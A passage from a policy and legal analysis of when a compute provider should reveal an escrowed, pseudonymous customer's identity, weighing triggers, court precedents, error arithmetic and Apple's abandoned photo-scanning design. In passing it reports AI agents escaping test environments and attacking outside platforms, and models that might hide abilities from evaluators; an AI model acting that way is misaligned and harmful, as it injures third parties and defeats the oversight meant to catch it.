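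A competitor could buy access to Tarn's agent, direct it to attack a third party and then report the attack. This would be worse than a false report because the harm would be real and an investigator would correctly trace it to Tarn's model. To protect Tarn, the rule would have to exclude harms that a user deliberately caused, but a developer might then blame a user for every failure.

### Minor events and misuse by strangers

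A broad definition of an incident is useful for learning about risks but much less suitable as a trigger for revealing a developer's identity. LawAI wants developers to report near misses, any circumvention of their controls, and any other incident they consider material to public safety. Read literally, circumvention might include a coding agent getting past a file restriction on its own test machine. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If every lesser event also triggered unmasking, few active developers would keep their pseudonyms for long.

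A trigger that counts harm by any user has a different problem, because it mainly detects popularity. If each of *n* users has a chance *p* of causing a qualifying incident in a year, the chance of at least one is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is one in ten million, a model with 100,000 users has about a 1% chance of setting off the trigger. A model with ten million users has a 63% chance, even if its developer was just as careful.

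Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make this worse. A stranger can remove the safety training from Tarn's model and use it for fraud. The extra training may take so little compute that no provider reports it, leaving only Tarn's original run with a code. The regulator would open Tarn's file, though Tarn may have done nothing wrong, and still not know who committed the fraud.

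Two exclusions in SB 53 would help. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that was already publicly available in a similar form, or if the model was combined with other software and didn't materially contribute to the harm. Someone would have to judge in each case whether the contribution was material. A clerk could more easily apply a rule that ignores incidents involving altered copies, provided the parameters of the model involved can be compared with those of the version Tarn released. But that rule would also keep Tarn's name hidden if it had released a dangerous model that needed only a small change to cause harm.

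### A report, a confirmed report or an attributed report

The regulator can choose how far along the chain to wait before it opens a file:

- a report is someone's claim that Tarn's model caused an incident
- a confirmed report means that an investigator has checked that the incident happened and meets the definition
- an attributed report means that the investigator has also traced it to the model and the run

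Suppose the regulator receives 100 reports, each naming a different pseudonymous customer's model. Twenty describe a real incident and name the right model, 20 describe a real incident but name the wrong model, and 60 describe no qualifying incident. Assume that confirmation works perfectly, and that attribution correctly links 15 of the 20 right models to their incidents but also wrongly links one of the 20 wrong models to an incident.

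| Files open on | Customers unmasked | Rightly unmasked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| A confirmed report | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| An attributed report | 16 | 15 | 94% |

These numbers are also invented, and no good ones exist yet to replace them. Cal OES's first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it will contain only anonymised totals.

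Attribution exposes far fewer harmless customers in this example, but misses five that the regulator had reason to unmask. It also takes time. Hugging Face got its answer in four days because OpenAI recognised its own agents, while an outside investigator might need months. Meanwhile, the regulator can send questions to K-4471 through the provider, and the provider can preserve the relevant records.

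Someone must also have the power to investigate. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. LawAI recommends powers to compel records and testimony and to examine the systems involved, and requiring developers to preserve evidence for five years. The provider would need to keep the sealed file for at least that long.

The investigator shouldn't depend on the developer for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The governor's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations itself, and the same arrangement would suit incident investigations.

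An attributed report seems the best trigger here. A confirmed report is good evidence of a harm but weak evidence about who trained the model, which is all the sealed file can reveal. As with a capability finding, only the step after the investigator signs would be automatic.

### Is it too late by then?

An incident trigger can't prevent the incident that sets it off. If the regulator used SB 53's catastrophic category, it could have to wait until an incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused more than $1 billion in damage. If Tarn's model had helped someone release a virus, identifying Tarn would do little to stop the outbreak. A regulator that wants to reach developers before a dangerous model spreads needs a different trigger.

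Many incidents leave the model running, though, so knowing who trained it can help prevent the next one. Newsom's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If Tarn's agent runs only on the chips K-4471 rents, the provider can switch it off without revealing anyone's name. If copies run elsewhere, the state needs to reach Tarn, which knows where they are and who has access to them. A court case also needs a defendant. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks, which he could hardly have done if he had known the company only by a code like K-4471.

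The OpenAI cases show how much this depends on reporting. OpenAI's agents caused incidents in May, June and July. If regulators had heard about the RubyGems incident promptly, they might have asked about the company's test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. Regulators already knew who OpenAI was, but the AI Office had no report of the earlier incident.

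## Whether identity should be released without a human decision

A regulator could let Tarn Labs' file open automatically, or it could ask an official or a judge to decide each time. Anyone who prefers automatic release has to defend three claims:

- officials who can choose whom to unmask will sometimes choose for bad reasons
- a fixed rule takes that choice away from them
- the rule's mistakes cost less than the abuses it prevents

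All three claims can be disputed. Even if they are right, a court might still require a human decision. Judges have ruled on similar questions about bank customers, hotel guests and airline passengers.

### Do officials misuse names?

Officials sometimes misuse their power to obtain private information. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose known members had lost jobs and received threats. The U.S. Supreme Court blocked the demand in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency told Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers, several of them to spy on a partner or former partner. An official who could read Tarn's file would be tempted more by money, because a competitor or an investor might pay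 well for the name.

A sceptic could answer that 12 cases in ten years is a low rate for such a large agency, and that logs, second signatures and criminal penalties can keep it low. Discretion can also help customers. If a group of hospitals crosses a compute threshold, an official with discretion can leave its file closed, which an automatic rule would not allow.

Logs and penalties only work after an official has read the name, and Tarn might never find out. But the people in the 2013 cases broke rules that already forbade what they did. A stricter rule about when to look would not have stopped them, though a file that nobody could open alone might have. The evidence of abuse is therefore a good reason to split the key to Tarn's file among several bodies, but a weaker reason to stop those bodies from using judgement.

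### Where the choice goes

The main objection to the second claim is that a rule only moves the choice to other people. Someone has to write the definition, keep the list or take the measurement, and any of these people can decide whether Tarn's file opens.

Defenders of rules reply that these people act in public and before they know whom the rule will affect. An official who sets the unmasking level at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can't easily use it against Tarn, because the level applies to everyone and anyone can criticise it. But this reply fits some of these people better than others.

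| Who makes the choice | In public? | Before knowing whom it affects? |
|---|---|---|
| Official who sets the compute level | Yes | Mostly |
| Provider that counts chip-hours | No | No, but a fixed formula leaves little room |
| Government that adds a name to a sanctions list | Yes, though often without full reasons | No |
| Evaluator who certifies a dangerous capability | Usually not | No, though it may know only the code |
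| Investigator who traces an incident | Usually not | No, though it may know only the code |

Even the official who sets the compute level may have a particular company in mind, because few companies train models this large. If the trade press reports in January that Tarn has booked 16,000 chips, an official who lowers the level in February knows that Tarn's file will open in April. The regulator can prevent such targeting by applying a new level only to runs booked after the level is published.

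A government that lists Tarn's owner is targeting a particular person, but it already knows his name and learns from the file only that he is behind K-4471. Evaluators and investigators are the harder case, because they work in private on a single customer. The pseudonym helps somewhat, since an investigator who knows only the code can't easily favour a friend or punish an enemy.

The second claim is therefore largely true of a compute threshold. It is much weaker for findings about capabilities and incidents, where a person still makes the important decision.

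### Mistakes against abuses

A fixed rule will expose some harmless customers whom a sensible official would have spared. Suppose it exposes *E* more of them a year than the official would, at a cost of *c* each, and prevents *A* abuses a year, at a cost of *d* each. The rule does less harm overall if

*E × c < A × d*

For example, the rule might wrongly expose five extra customers a year to a regulator with a duty of secrecy, and each might lose $1 million as a result. An abuse might cost its victim $20 million, since somebody who unmasks a customer for a bad reason probably intends to use the name. The rule would then have to prevent more than one abuse every four years to prevent more harm than it causes.

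These figures are invented, and *A* would be very hard to measure, because officials hide abuses while a wrong unmasking leaves a record. The comparison also leaves out dangerous customers whom the rule would miss but an alert official would catch. Nobody can therefore show that the third claim is right, though it may be.

A better defence is that a regulator can reduce *E* without giving anyone the power to choose. A reviewer who only checks the record, as an analyst would for a name match, could remove many mistakes caused by bad data. This wouldn't help the hospitals, because their record is accurate and the rule is at fault.

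### Asking a court first

American courts developed a procedure for unmasking people case by case when companies and politicians began to sue anonymous critics on the internet. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out these steps:

1. The person suing tries to notify the anonymous critic and allows time for a reply.
2. They identify the exact statements they object to.
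3. They produce evidence for each part of their claim.
4. The judge weighs the critic's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite, a software company, failed to get one critic's name because it hadn't shown that his posts on a Yahoo message board had harmed it.

The Delaware Supreme Court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), in which a town councilman wanted the name of someone who had insulted him on a blog. The court kept the notice requirement, dropped the separate weighing step, and required the plaintiff to have enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge dismisses claims too weak for a trial. The councilman lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the posts as statements of fact.

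In Tarn's case, the regulator would explain to a judge why it wanted K-4471's name. The provider would forward the notice, and Tarn's lawyers could answer using the code. Under the *Dendrite* test, the judge might refuse even a strong request if the regulator could get its answers by sending questions through the provider. Under the *Cahill* test, strong evidence would be enough. Both tests protect speech, so a court might not apply them if it decided that renting chips isn't speech. Notifying the customer also gives it time to move its model elsewhere.

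Tax law has a quicker procedure. In *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court let the Internal Revenue Service demand bank records without naming the taxpayer it was looking for. Congress responded in 1976 by requiring the service to persuade a judge first, in a hearing that the unknown taxpayer doesn't attend. The service must show three things:

- the investigation concerns a particular person or an identifiable group
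- there is a reasonable basis for thinking that they may have broken tax law
- the information isn't readily available elsewhere

This may be the closest existing model for deciding case by case whether to reveal a compute customer's identity. It avoids warning the customer, but nobody argues the customer's side.

The usual objection to prior review, that there are too many cases, is weak for large training runs. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast for 2028 is roughly 34 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a court could easily hear that many cases a year. The objection has been raised about France's Hadopi scheme, which identified people who shared copyrighted files online. According to the legal journal eucrim, France's highest administrative court thought prior review nearly impracticable at that scheme's volume of cases.

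### Compulsory reports in American law

If Congress ordered providers to release a customer's name when a training run reached a fixed compute level, the closest precedent would be *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Banks argued that the duty to report cash transactions above $10,000 was an unreasonable search. The Supreme Court disagreed because the reports covered only unusually large transactions, banks already had much of the information, and the requirement was limited and related to a real concern of Congress. A rule based on a published compute level would share most of these features, since the provider already has the customer's name and bill.

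The Court didn't decide whether the reports violated the customers' own rights. None of the depositors who sued had claimed to make cash transactions above $10,000, so they lacked standing, the right to bring that challenge. Two years later, the Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that people have no protected privacy interest in the account records their bank holds, which makes a claim by Tarn look difficult.

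Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun were in the six-to-three majority, but Powell wrote for both that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions. He objected to leaving the balance between society and the individual to "unreviewed executive discretion" instead of a neutral magistrate. An automatic trigger would meet only half of this objection, because it would remove officials' discretion without adding a magistrate's review.

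The ruling also covered records that banks had to keep but did not have to send to the government. The Court found that this requirement did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, partly because the government could see the records only through ordinary legal process, such as a summons. Releasing an escrowed identity on a judge's order resembles this arrangement, but a defense of automatic release would have to rely on the Court's reasoning about cash reports.

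Courts scrutinize disclosures more closely when they threaten freedom of association. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors. California had promised to keep the names confidential, but it collected them from every charity and rarely used them to start an investigation. A commercial laboratory would struggle to claim the same freedom, though a political group that trained its own model might have a stronger claim.

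### The right to object before complying

Los Angeles once required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. In June 2015, the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show police the records by five votes to four (SCOTUSblog, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*), because the city could penalise a hotel for refusing before the hotel had a chance to have a neutral person review the demand.

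Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) explains that the city could still inspect hotel registers if it allowed a review whenever a hotel objected, perhaps through something like a subpoena. Businesses in "closely regulated" industries get less protection, but EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: alcohol, guns, mining and automobile junkyards. Cloud computing is probably not a fifth, although export controls on AI chips give the government a better argument than it had for hotels.

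A compute trigger is more like a bank report than a hotel inspection, because no officer chooses the customer or the timing. It would still be prudent to let a provider object before it faces a fine, perhaps only about whether the count or the match is correct. If nobody objected, the file would open without review.

The right in *Patel* belonged to the hotel, so Tarn might have to rely on its provider to object. A provider that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may prefer to hand over the name. A statute could give the customer its own right to object, under its code rather than its name.

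### Facts and opinions

Lu's distinction between objective figures and subjective assessments comes mainly from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Under a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally make a business disclose information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu expects this test to allow the government to require names, payment details, IP addresses, and records of when a run took place and how much compute it used.

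Courts might apply a stricter test to a duty to report models capable of malicious use, because the provider would have to judge the model's purpose and abilities. An independent evaluator's certificate would avoid most of this problem, because the provider would only have to act on the certificate's existence. A customer forced to declare its own model dangerous could raise the same objection as a provider. But Tarn is Canadian, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

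Lu also expects compute totals and other billing records to fall outside the Fourth Amendment. Courts have treated dialed phone numbers the same way, because the caller gives them to the telephone company. Encrypted training data would probably remain protected.

Automatic flags are more of a problem if the government wants more than the customer's name. Some online services use software to detect images of child abuse, and Lu describes a split among federal appeals courts over whether agents may open a flagged file without a warrant if no employee has looked at it. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits held that the agents had gone further than the company's own search, while the Fifth and Sixth accepted similar searches. If a trigger released Tarn's model or private files along with its name, the lack of human review could weaken the government's case.

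### Airline passengers and human review

European judges have been more suspicious of automatic results. EU law requires airlines to send booking records to a national passenger information unit, whose software compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the law, but only on a strict reading.

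They noted that individual review found at least five out of six people the software picked out in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches, so its precision was at most about 17%. Staff at the unit must check every match before passing it to the police, even a match with a database of wanted people, and must hold it back if they find no grounds for reasonable suspicion. This requires much more than checking that two records describe the same person. The police may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on the automated result alone.

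The error rate doesn't carry over to compute, because the software worked with unverified bookings, whereas a provider would have metered Tarn's chips and checked Tarn's identity. What rate would be acceptable is also unclear. According to an article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, the court never said how many false matches make such a system disproportionate.

The rules for stored records are a closer parallel to escrow. After six months, the passenger information unit masks the details that identify a passenger. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority that wants a passenger's record later must give reasons in a specific case and, except in urgent cases, first get approval from a court or an independent body. The unit can't approve the release itself. If the same rules applied to Tarn's file, no trigger could open it automatically.

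The judges also set limits on the choices people make earlier in the process. They required objective and non-discriminatory grounds for putting someone in a database, and regular review of the criteria to reduce false matches. They ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review. A provider that used such software to decide what counts as a training run might face the same objection.

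### A softer line in 2024

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) issued a more permissive ruling on when the Hadopi scheme needed prior review. Copyright holders collected the internet addresses of people who shared files illegally, and the Hadopi agency automatically obtained the matching names to send warnings.

The judges allowed access to names without review if strict safeguards kept the agency from learning much about anyone's private life. Before the agency could link a repeat offender's name to the works that person had shared, a court or an independent body had to review the case, and it could not leave that review to software alone. The ruling dismayed La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that helped bring the case. Its *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) argues that the ruling authorises mass, automated access to identities, even for petty purposes.

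Tarn's file looks more like the early stage of Hadopi than like years of travel records. The regulator would learn from it who is behind a run of known size and date, but very little about anyone's private life. The comparison is weaker for a capability or incident trigger, because the regulator would also learn that the customer was connected to something dangerous or harmful.

### Article 22 and companies

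Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. EU or national law can authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards. Article 22 may still apply when an official signs off on the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

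Article 22 protects only people, so Tarn couldn't rely on it if it rented chips in Frankfurt and crossed a compute threshold. A researcher who rented chips in her own name could. An owner of Tarn probably could too, if the company's file was opened because the owner personally matched a sanctions list. The Court of Justice held in 2010 that a company can claim data-protection rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights only if its official name identifies a person. "Oreski GmbH" might therefore have a Charter claim that Tarn lacks.

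The GDPR also doesn't cover every authority. In the passenger case, it applied to the airlines' part of the work, while a separate directive governed the police's part. So the choice of regulator would affect which rules apply to unmasking.

### Which triggers could work without review

No court has ruled on a scheme like Tarn's. The next table is therefore a judgement, based on these cases, about whether the last step, from the finished record to the open file, could lawfully happen without human review.

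| Trigger | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Probably, with a fixed formula and a chance to object | Probably for a company, doubtful for an individual |
| Sanctions-list match | Probably, if a unique identifier matches | Probably not if the match concerns a person |
| Dangerous capability | Perhaps, after an independent evaluator's finding | Uncertain, even after such a finding |
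| Incident | Perhaps, after an investigator has traced it to the model | Probably not if the name is for a criminal investigation |

The compute threshold is the easiest trigger to defend, because it relies on a number the provider already records and crossing it does not imply guilt. A list match can be just as mechanical in the United States, but the European passenger ruling requires human review of database matches. A capability or incident trigger already includes a human finding. In Europe that might not be enough, since the person who made the finding may not be independent of the authority seeking the name and may never have considered the customer's privacy.

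The largest uncertainty in American law is whether the customer has any claim of its own. *Miller* suggests it doesn't. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to records of where a person's phone had been, because they revealed so much about the person's life. A name and a compute total reveal far less, but Tarn would have a better argument if the file also held months of staff logins, as the draft US rule of 2024 would have required. In Europe, the main open question is how far the safeguards for passengers extend to a company whose file also names its owners and staff.

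## Combining triggers and releasing identity in stages

A regulator can watch for all four events at once, but it must decide how many have to occur before Tarn Labs' file opens. The effect of that choice on errors is easy to work out if the triggers are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one doesn't change the chance of a false alarm on another.

Suppose the triggers wrongly flag 1%, 2%, 3% and 0.5% of harmless customers in a year. The chance that a harmless customer avoids all four is

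*0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.995 ≈ 93.6%*

If any one trigger is enough, the other 6.4% lose their pseudonyms. About 6.2% set off exactly one trigger, so requiring two triggers would expose only about 0.14%. The table also assumes that each trigger detects 60% of targets and that 10 of 10,000 customers are targets.

| Triggers required | Harmless customers unmasked | Targets unmasked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
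| Any one | 6.4% | 97% | 1.5% |
| Two | 0.14% | 82% | 37% |
| Three | 0.001% | 48% | 98% |
| All four | Almost none | 13% | Almost 100% |

Requiring two triggers instead of one looks like a very good tradeoff, since it spares about 98% of the harmless customers but misses about a sixth of the targets.

Requiring two triggers can also save work. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that running two medical tests in sequence gives the same errors as running both on everyone. If opening the file requires both a compute crossing and a capability finding, the regulator can check compute first and test capability only for the customers flagged. If the compute check has a 1% false-alarm rate and detects 60% of targets, about 106 of the 10,000 customers would need the expensive capability test. However, any target the compute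 check misses would never get the capability test.

### Triggers that fail together

Real triggers are unlikely to be independent, mainly because a laboratory's size affects many of them. A large, harmless laboratory uses more compute than a small one, builds more capable models, has more users who might cause an incident, and has more shareholders whose names resemble a name on a list.

Suppose large companies make up a tenth of harmless customers and cause all the false alarms, so each trigger's false-alarm rate for them is ten times the average. Each trigger still wrongly flags the same share of harmless customers overall. Requiring only one trigger now exposes 5.2% of harmless customers, slightly fewer than before, because several alarms often fall on the same company. Requiring two triggers exposes 1.2%, more than eight times as many as before, and precision falls from 37% to about 7%.

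*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes that when either of two tests is enough, the false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates. The same holds for four triggers, so their combined false-alarm rate is at most 6.5%. If every harmless customer who set off one trigger also set off exactly one other, the two-trigger rule would expose half of that, or 3.25%.

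Correlation between tests also limits detection. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined patients who took the same bowel-cancer test twice. The two tests together detected 90% of cancers, no more than a single test, because the second missed the same patient as the first. Two independent tests should have detected 99%. Only ten of the patients had cancer, so the 90% figure is rough, but two evaluations of Tarn's model could similarly both miss an ability that the model hides.

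Different triggers can also catch different targets. A sanctioned arms maker that trains a small model may match a list and set off no other trigger, so a rule requiring two triggers would never identify it. The 82% in the table assumes that every target could set off every trigger, which is false if the triggers serve different purposes. Requiring two triggers makes sense only when both are evidence of the same thing.

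A mixed rule that opens the file after one strong trigger or two weak ones would probably work better. Böttcher and colleagues found that a rule of this kind was among the most efficient ways to combine three Covid tests. It counted a patient as infected if the most specific test was positive or if both of the others were. By their formulas, which again assume independence, it would detect about 85% of infections with almost no false alarms, while each test alone detected 68% to 75%. For compute customers, a passport number match could count as a strong trigger and crossing a compute threshold as a weak one.

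### Apple's thirty matches

Apple produced the best-known design that requires repeated matches before revealing anything. In August 2021 it announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint meant to stay the same when someone resizes or crops the picture. It would then compare the hash with a list that included a hash only if child-safety organisations under at least two governments had supplied it.

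The phone would upload the result of each comparison in encrypted form. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* describes how a technique called threshold secret sharing would keep these results unreadable until an account had enough matches. Below that number, Apple couldn't even count the matches, because the phone would mix in dummy results. Above it, Apple (2021) planned to proceed in steps:

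1. Apple's servers decrypt the matching results, each with a low-resolution copy of the photo, and learn nothing about the other photos.
2. A second, independent hash checks the copies.
3. An employee looks at them.
4. If the employee confirms the match, Apple disables the account and reports the user to a child-safety organisation, which works with the police.

Apple tested its hash, NeuralHash, on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. It then chose a threshold of 30 matches, which it claimed kept the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

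The arithmetic is correct if the errors are independent. An account with a million photos would have one false match on average and a 63% chance of at least one, so a threshold of one match would wrongly flag most accounts of that size. The chance of 30 or more false matches is less than one in 10³². For an account with five million photos, the chance is still well below one in a trillion.

The assumption of independence is the weak point here too. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objects that outsiders know nothing about the test photos, and that the hash may produce false matches more often for some kinds of image than for others. Someone whose photos are mostly of those kinds could collect false matches much faster than the average user.

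Deliberate attacks are worse. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that outsiders took barely two weeks to reconstruct an early version of NeuralHash from iPhone software. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had created collisions, in which a picture's hash matches that of an unrelated picture. Anyone who can make one collision can make thirty, so the threshold offers little protection against an attempt to frame someone. That protection would have to come from the second hash, which Apple planned to keep secret, and from the employee who looked at the pictures.

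Apple paused the plan after a month of protests and gave it up in December 2022. It explained why in an August 2023 letter, which Pitz reproduces in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. Apple had concluded that it couldn't build the system without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". It feared that data thieves would exploit the scanning, and that a tool for one kind of content would lead to searches for others, such as political activity. It mentioned innocent people caught by other companies' scans, but not collisions or the one-in-a-trillion claim. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026) suggests another reason, which could also be true: NeuralHash "apparently wasn't as good" as PhotoDNA, an older tool that Apple's competitors use.

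Dropping the plan harmed victims, because Apple would otherwise have searched for images of them. Two of them sued, but a US judge dismissed the case in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*. She ruled that Apple was immune under Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content their users create. She also remarked that federal law didn't require Apple to search for such images, and that lawmakers could fix the problem but her court could not.

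A compute scheme could copy Apple's hidden count and gradual disclosure, but it could hardly use the same threshold of thirty matches. An iCloud account can hold many thousands of photos, while Tarn has one large run, eight names in its file and, ideally, no incidents. Testing Tarn's model three times would also provide less evidence than three independent tests, because the model and method would be the same each time.

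Abelson and colleagues also warn that governments could press Apple to lower the threshold. Apple promised never to set it below what a one-in-a-trillion error rate required, but if the largest library held a million photos, a threshold of 15 matches would have met that requirement. An unmasking rule therefore needs to fix the threshold itself, since a promise about error rates would still allow the threshold to change.

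### When a required proof doesn't arrive

A customer can keep several triggers from firing by providing no information. The remedy is a backstop trigger that treats silence as an event, as the November 2026 export rule in effect does for data centers:

*unmask if proof P has not arrived by deadline D*

The proof could be a test certificate, a yearly confirmation of who owns the company, or a signed statement of which jobs belong to which model. Two clerks checking whether a file arrived by 30 May will reach the same answer, even if neither understands its contents.

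A trigger that fires when a customer misses a proof deadline also exposes harmless customers. Suppose 100 customers must each send four proofs a year. Two refuse because they have something to hide, and the other 98 have a 2% chance of missing each deadline because of a software fault, an illness or a full mailbox. Over a year, the trigger exposes the two who refuse and, on average, between seven and eight harmless customers. Its precision, the share of exposed customers who have something to hide, is therefore about 21%. If the rule allows ten more working days, and nine in ten late proofs arrive in that time, the trigger exposes fewer than one harmless customer a year on average and its precision rises to about 72%.

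These rates are guesses, and they would probably vary with the size of the organization. A large laboratory has a department for this work, but at Tarn, which has sixty staff, it may fall to one person, who could be away at the deadline. Some faults would also affect everyone at once. If the regulator's website fails on the day of the deadline, a badly written rule would reveal the identity of every customer who had not yet filed.

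A few rules would prevent most of this. An outage should extend the deadline by the same length of time, and the website should issue a signed receipt for each proof, so nobody can later claim the proof never arrived. A provider could also pause new bookings before anyone opens the file, which would alert a customer who had merely forgotten.

No extension will catch a customer who sends a false proof on time. The trigger catches customers who are disorganised or openly uncooperative, so it works best to support the other triggers and fairly poorly as the main way to find dangerous developers.

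### Releasing a little at a time

Unmasking can happen in stages. Apple's plan started with an unreadable count, then revealed small pictures, then involved an employee, and only then an outside organisation. A compute scheme could have three stages after the pseudonymous report.

| Stage | What the regulator or others learn | What could release it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | One fact, such as the country of the customer's headquarters | One weak trigger |
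| Identity | The name and owners, for one office that may not pass them on | One strong trigger or two weak ones |
| Wider disclosure | The name, for other agencies, victims or the public | A court order |

If false alarms are independent and occur at the rates above, about 635 of 9,990 harmless customers would set off at least one trigger in a year, but only about 14 would set off two. If all the triggers were weak, most of the wrongly flagged customers would have only their country revealed, not their name.

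Revealing only a customer's country can still identify the customer. Suppose 40 customers have reported large runs: 25 American, six British, four French, four Japanese, and Tarn Labs, the only Canadian. A regulator who learns that the customer is Canadian then knows almost as much as if it had learned the name. The program could release a country only if at least five customers share it, and otherwise give a broader group. Tarn would appear as "outside the US and the UK", along with eight others. If the regulator only needs to know whether the headquarters is in an embargoed country, the provider can reveal even less by answering just yes or no.

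A person should probably decide whether a case goes to the last stage, even if the rest of the scheme is automatic. Few cases will get that far, and nobody can take back a name once it is public.

### Notice, correction and expiry

Before a weak trigger takes effect, the provider could tell the customer which trigger fired and show it the record. Tarn would then have five working days to object, under its code, that the record is wrong. An independent reviewer would check the chip-hours or the receipt, but would not consider whether Tarn deserves to stay hidden. (In Europe, human review may have to go further than this.)

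If the file opens by mistake, the regulator should delete the name and anything derived from it, and tell everyone who received the name to do the same. Tarn also needs a new code, since the official who read the file knows that K-4471 is Tarn. The new code has to replace the old one on past reports too, or the regulator could link the two. Deletion keeps the name out of databases and other people's hands, but it can't fully restore the pseudonym, because an official might still recognise a run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that started on 1 March.

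Old files should expire, because the risk grows with every year of storage. At a false-alarm rate of 6.4% a year, a harmless customer has a 28% chance of a false alarm over five years and a 48% chance over ten. But incidents can surface late, so the file has to be kept for longer than the model is likely to be used. Expiry five years after the last reported run would be a reasonable start, with an extension if an investigation is open. The key-holders can then destroy their shares of the key. After that, no trigger will release Tarn's name, though the provider may still have it on old invoices.

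The list of triggers should expire as well. Apple feared that a tool built for one purpose would be used for others, and an escrow scheme runs the same risk, because adding a trigger takes almost no work once the files exist. Each trigger could lapse after two years unless the regulator publishes how often it fired and how often it was wrong, and then renews it. New triggers should not apply to files that customers created under the old list.

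### Delays that an urgent case can't afford

Tarn's model has 300 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 600 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about eight minutes. A customer given five days' notice therefore has plenty of time to move its model.

| Safeguard | Would it defeat an urgent trigger? |
|---|---|
| Notice and time to object before release | Yes, for a list match, a confirmed dangerous capability or an incident that is still going on |
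| Waiting for a second trigger | Yes, and the second may never come |
| Releasing an attribute first | Yes, if the name has to wait for a separate step |
| Extra days for a missing proof | Only if the missing proof conceals something urgent |
| A court order for wider disclosure | Not for the first authority, but it could delay a warning to victims |
| Deletion and review of the list | No |
| Expiry of old files | Only if an incident comes to light after the file has gone |

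For urgent triggers, the order has to change. A single office gets access to the file at once, the provider tells the customer within a day, and the customer can object afterwards. A mistake then does more harm, because deletion is the only remedy, so these triggers need better evidence than the others. The rule also has to specify in advance which triggers are urgent. If officials could declare an emergency for a particular customer, they would regain the discretion that automatic triggers are meant to remove.

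The provider could instead freeze the stored model first and then give notice. This works only if the customer has no other copy, and freezing it during a run leaves expensive chips idle.

### Tarn goes through the whole procedure

Suppose a regulator adopts these rules:

- The weak triggers are a run that reaches 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counted at 40% utilisation, and a test certificate that is more than ten working days late.
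- The strong triggers are a match on a unique identifier, a dangerous capability that an independent evaluator has confirmed, and an incident that an investigator has traced to the model. All three are urgent.
- One weak trigger releases an attribute after five working days' notice, while two weak triggers or one strong one release the name to a single office.
- For a late certificate, the ten extra days also serve as the notice period.
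- Wider disclosure, correction, expiry and review work as described above.

| Date | What happens | What the regulator knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Tarn's run starts | K-4471, its chips and the expected size |
| 24 April | The run reaches 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Tarn doesn't dispute the count | From early May, that the headquarters is outside the US and the UK |
| 28 May | An evaluator finds no dangerous capability and sends the certificate, but the provider files it under K-4417 | Nothing new |
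| Mid-June | The certificate appears to be ten working days late, so the file opens | Tarn's name and owners |
| Late June | Tarn produces its signed receipt, and the reviewer confirms the mistake | Officially, only a new code, K-5120 |
| November | An investigator traces the attack on the hospital to Tarn's model, and the file opens again | Tarn's name and owners |

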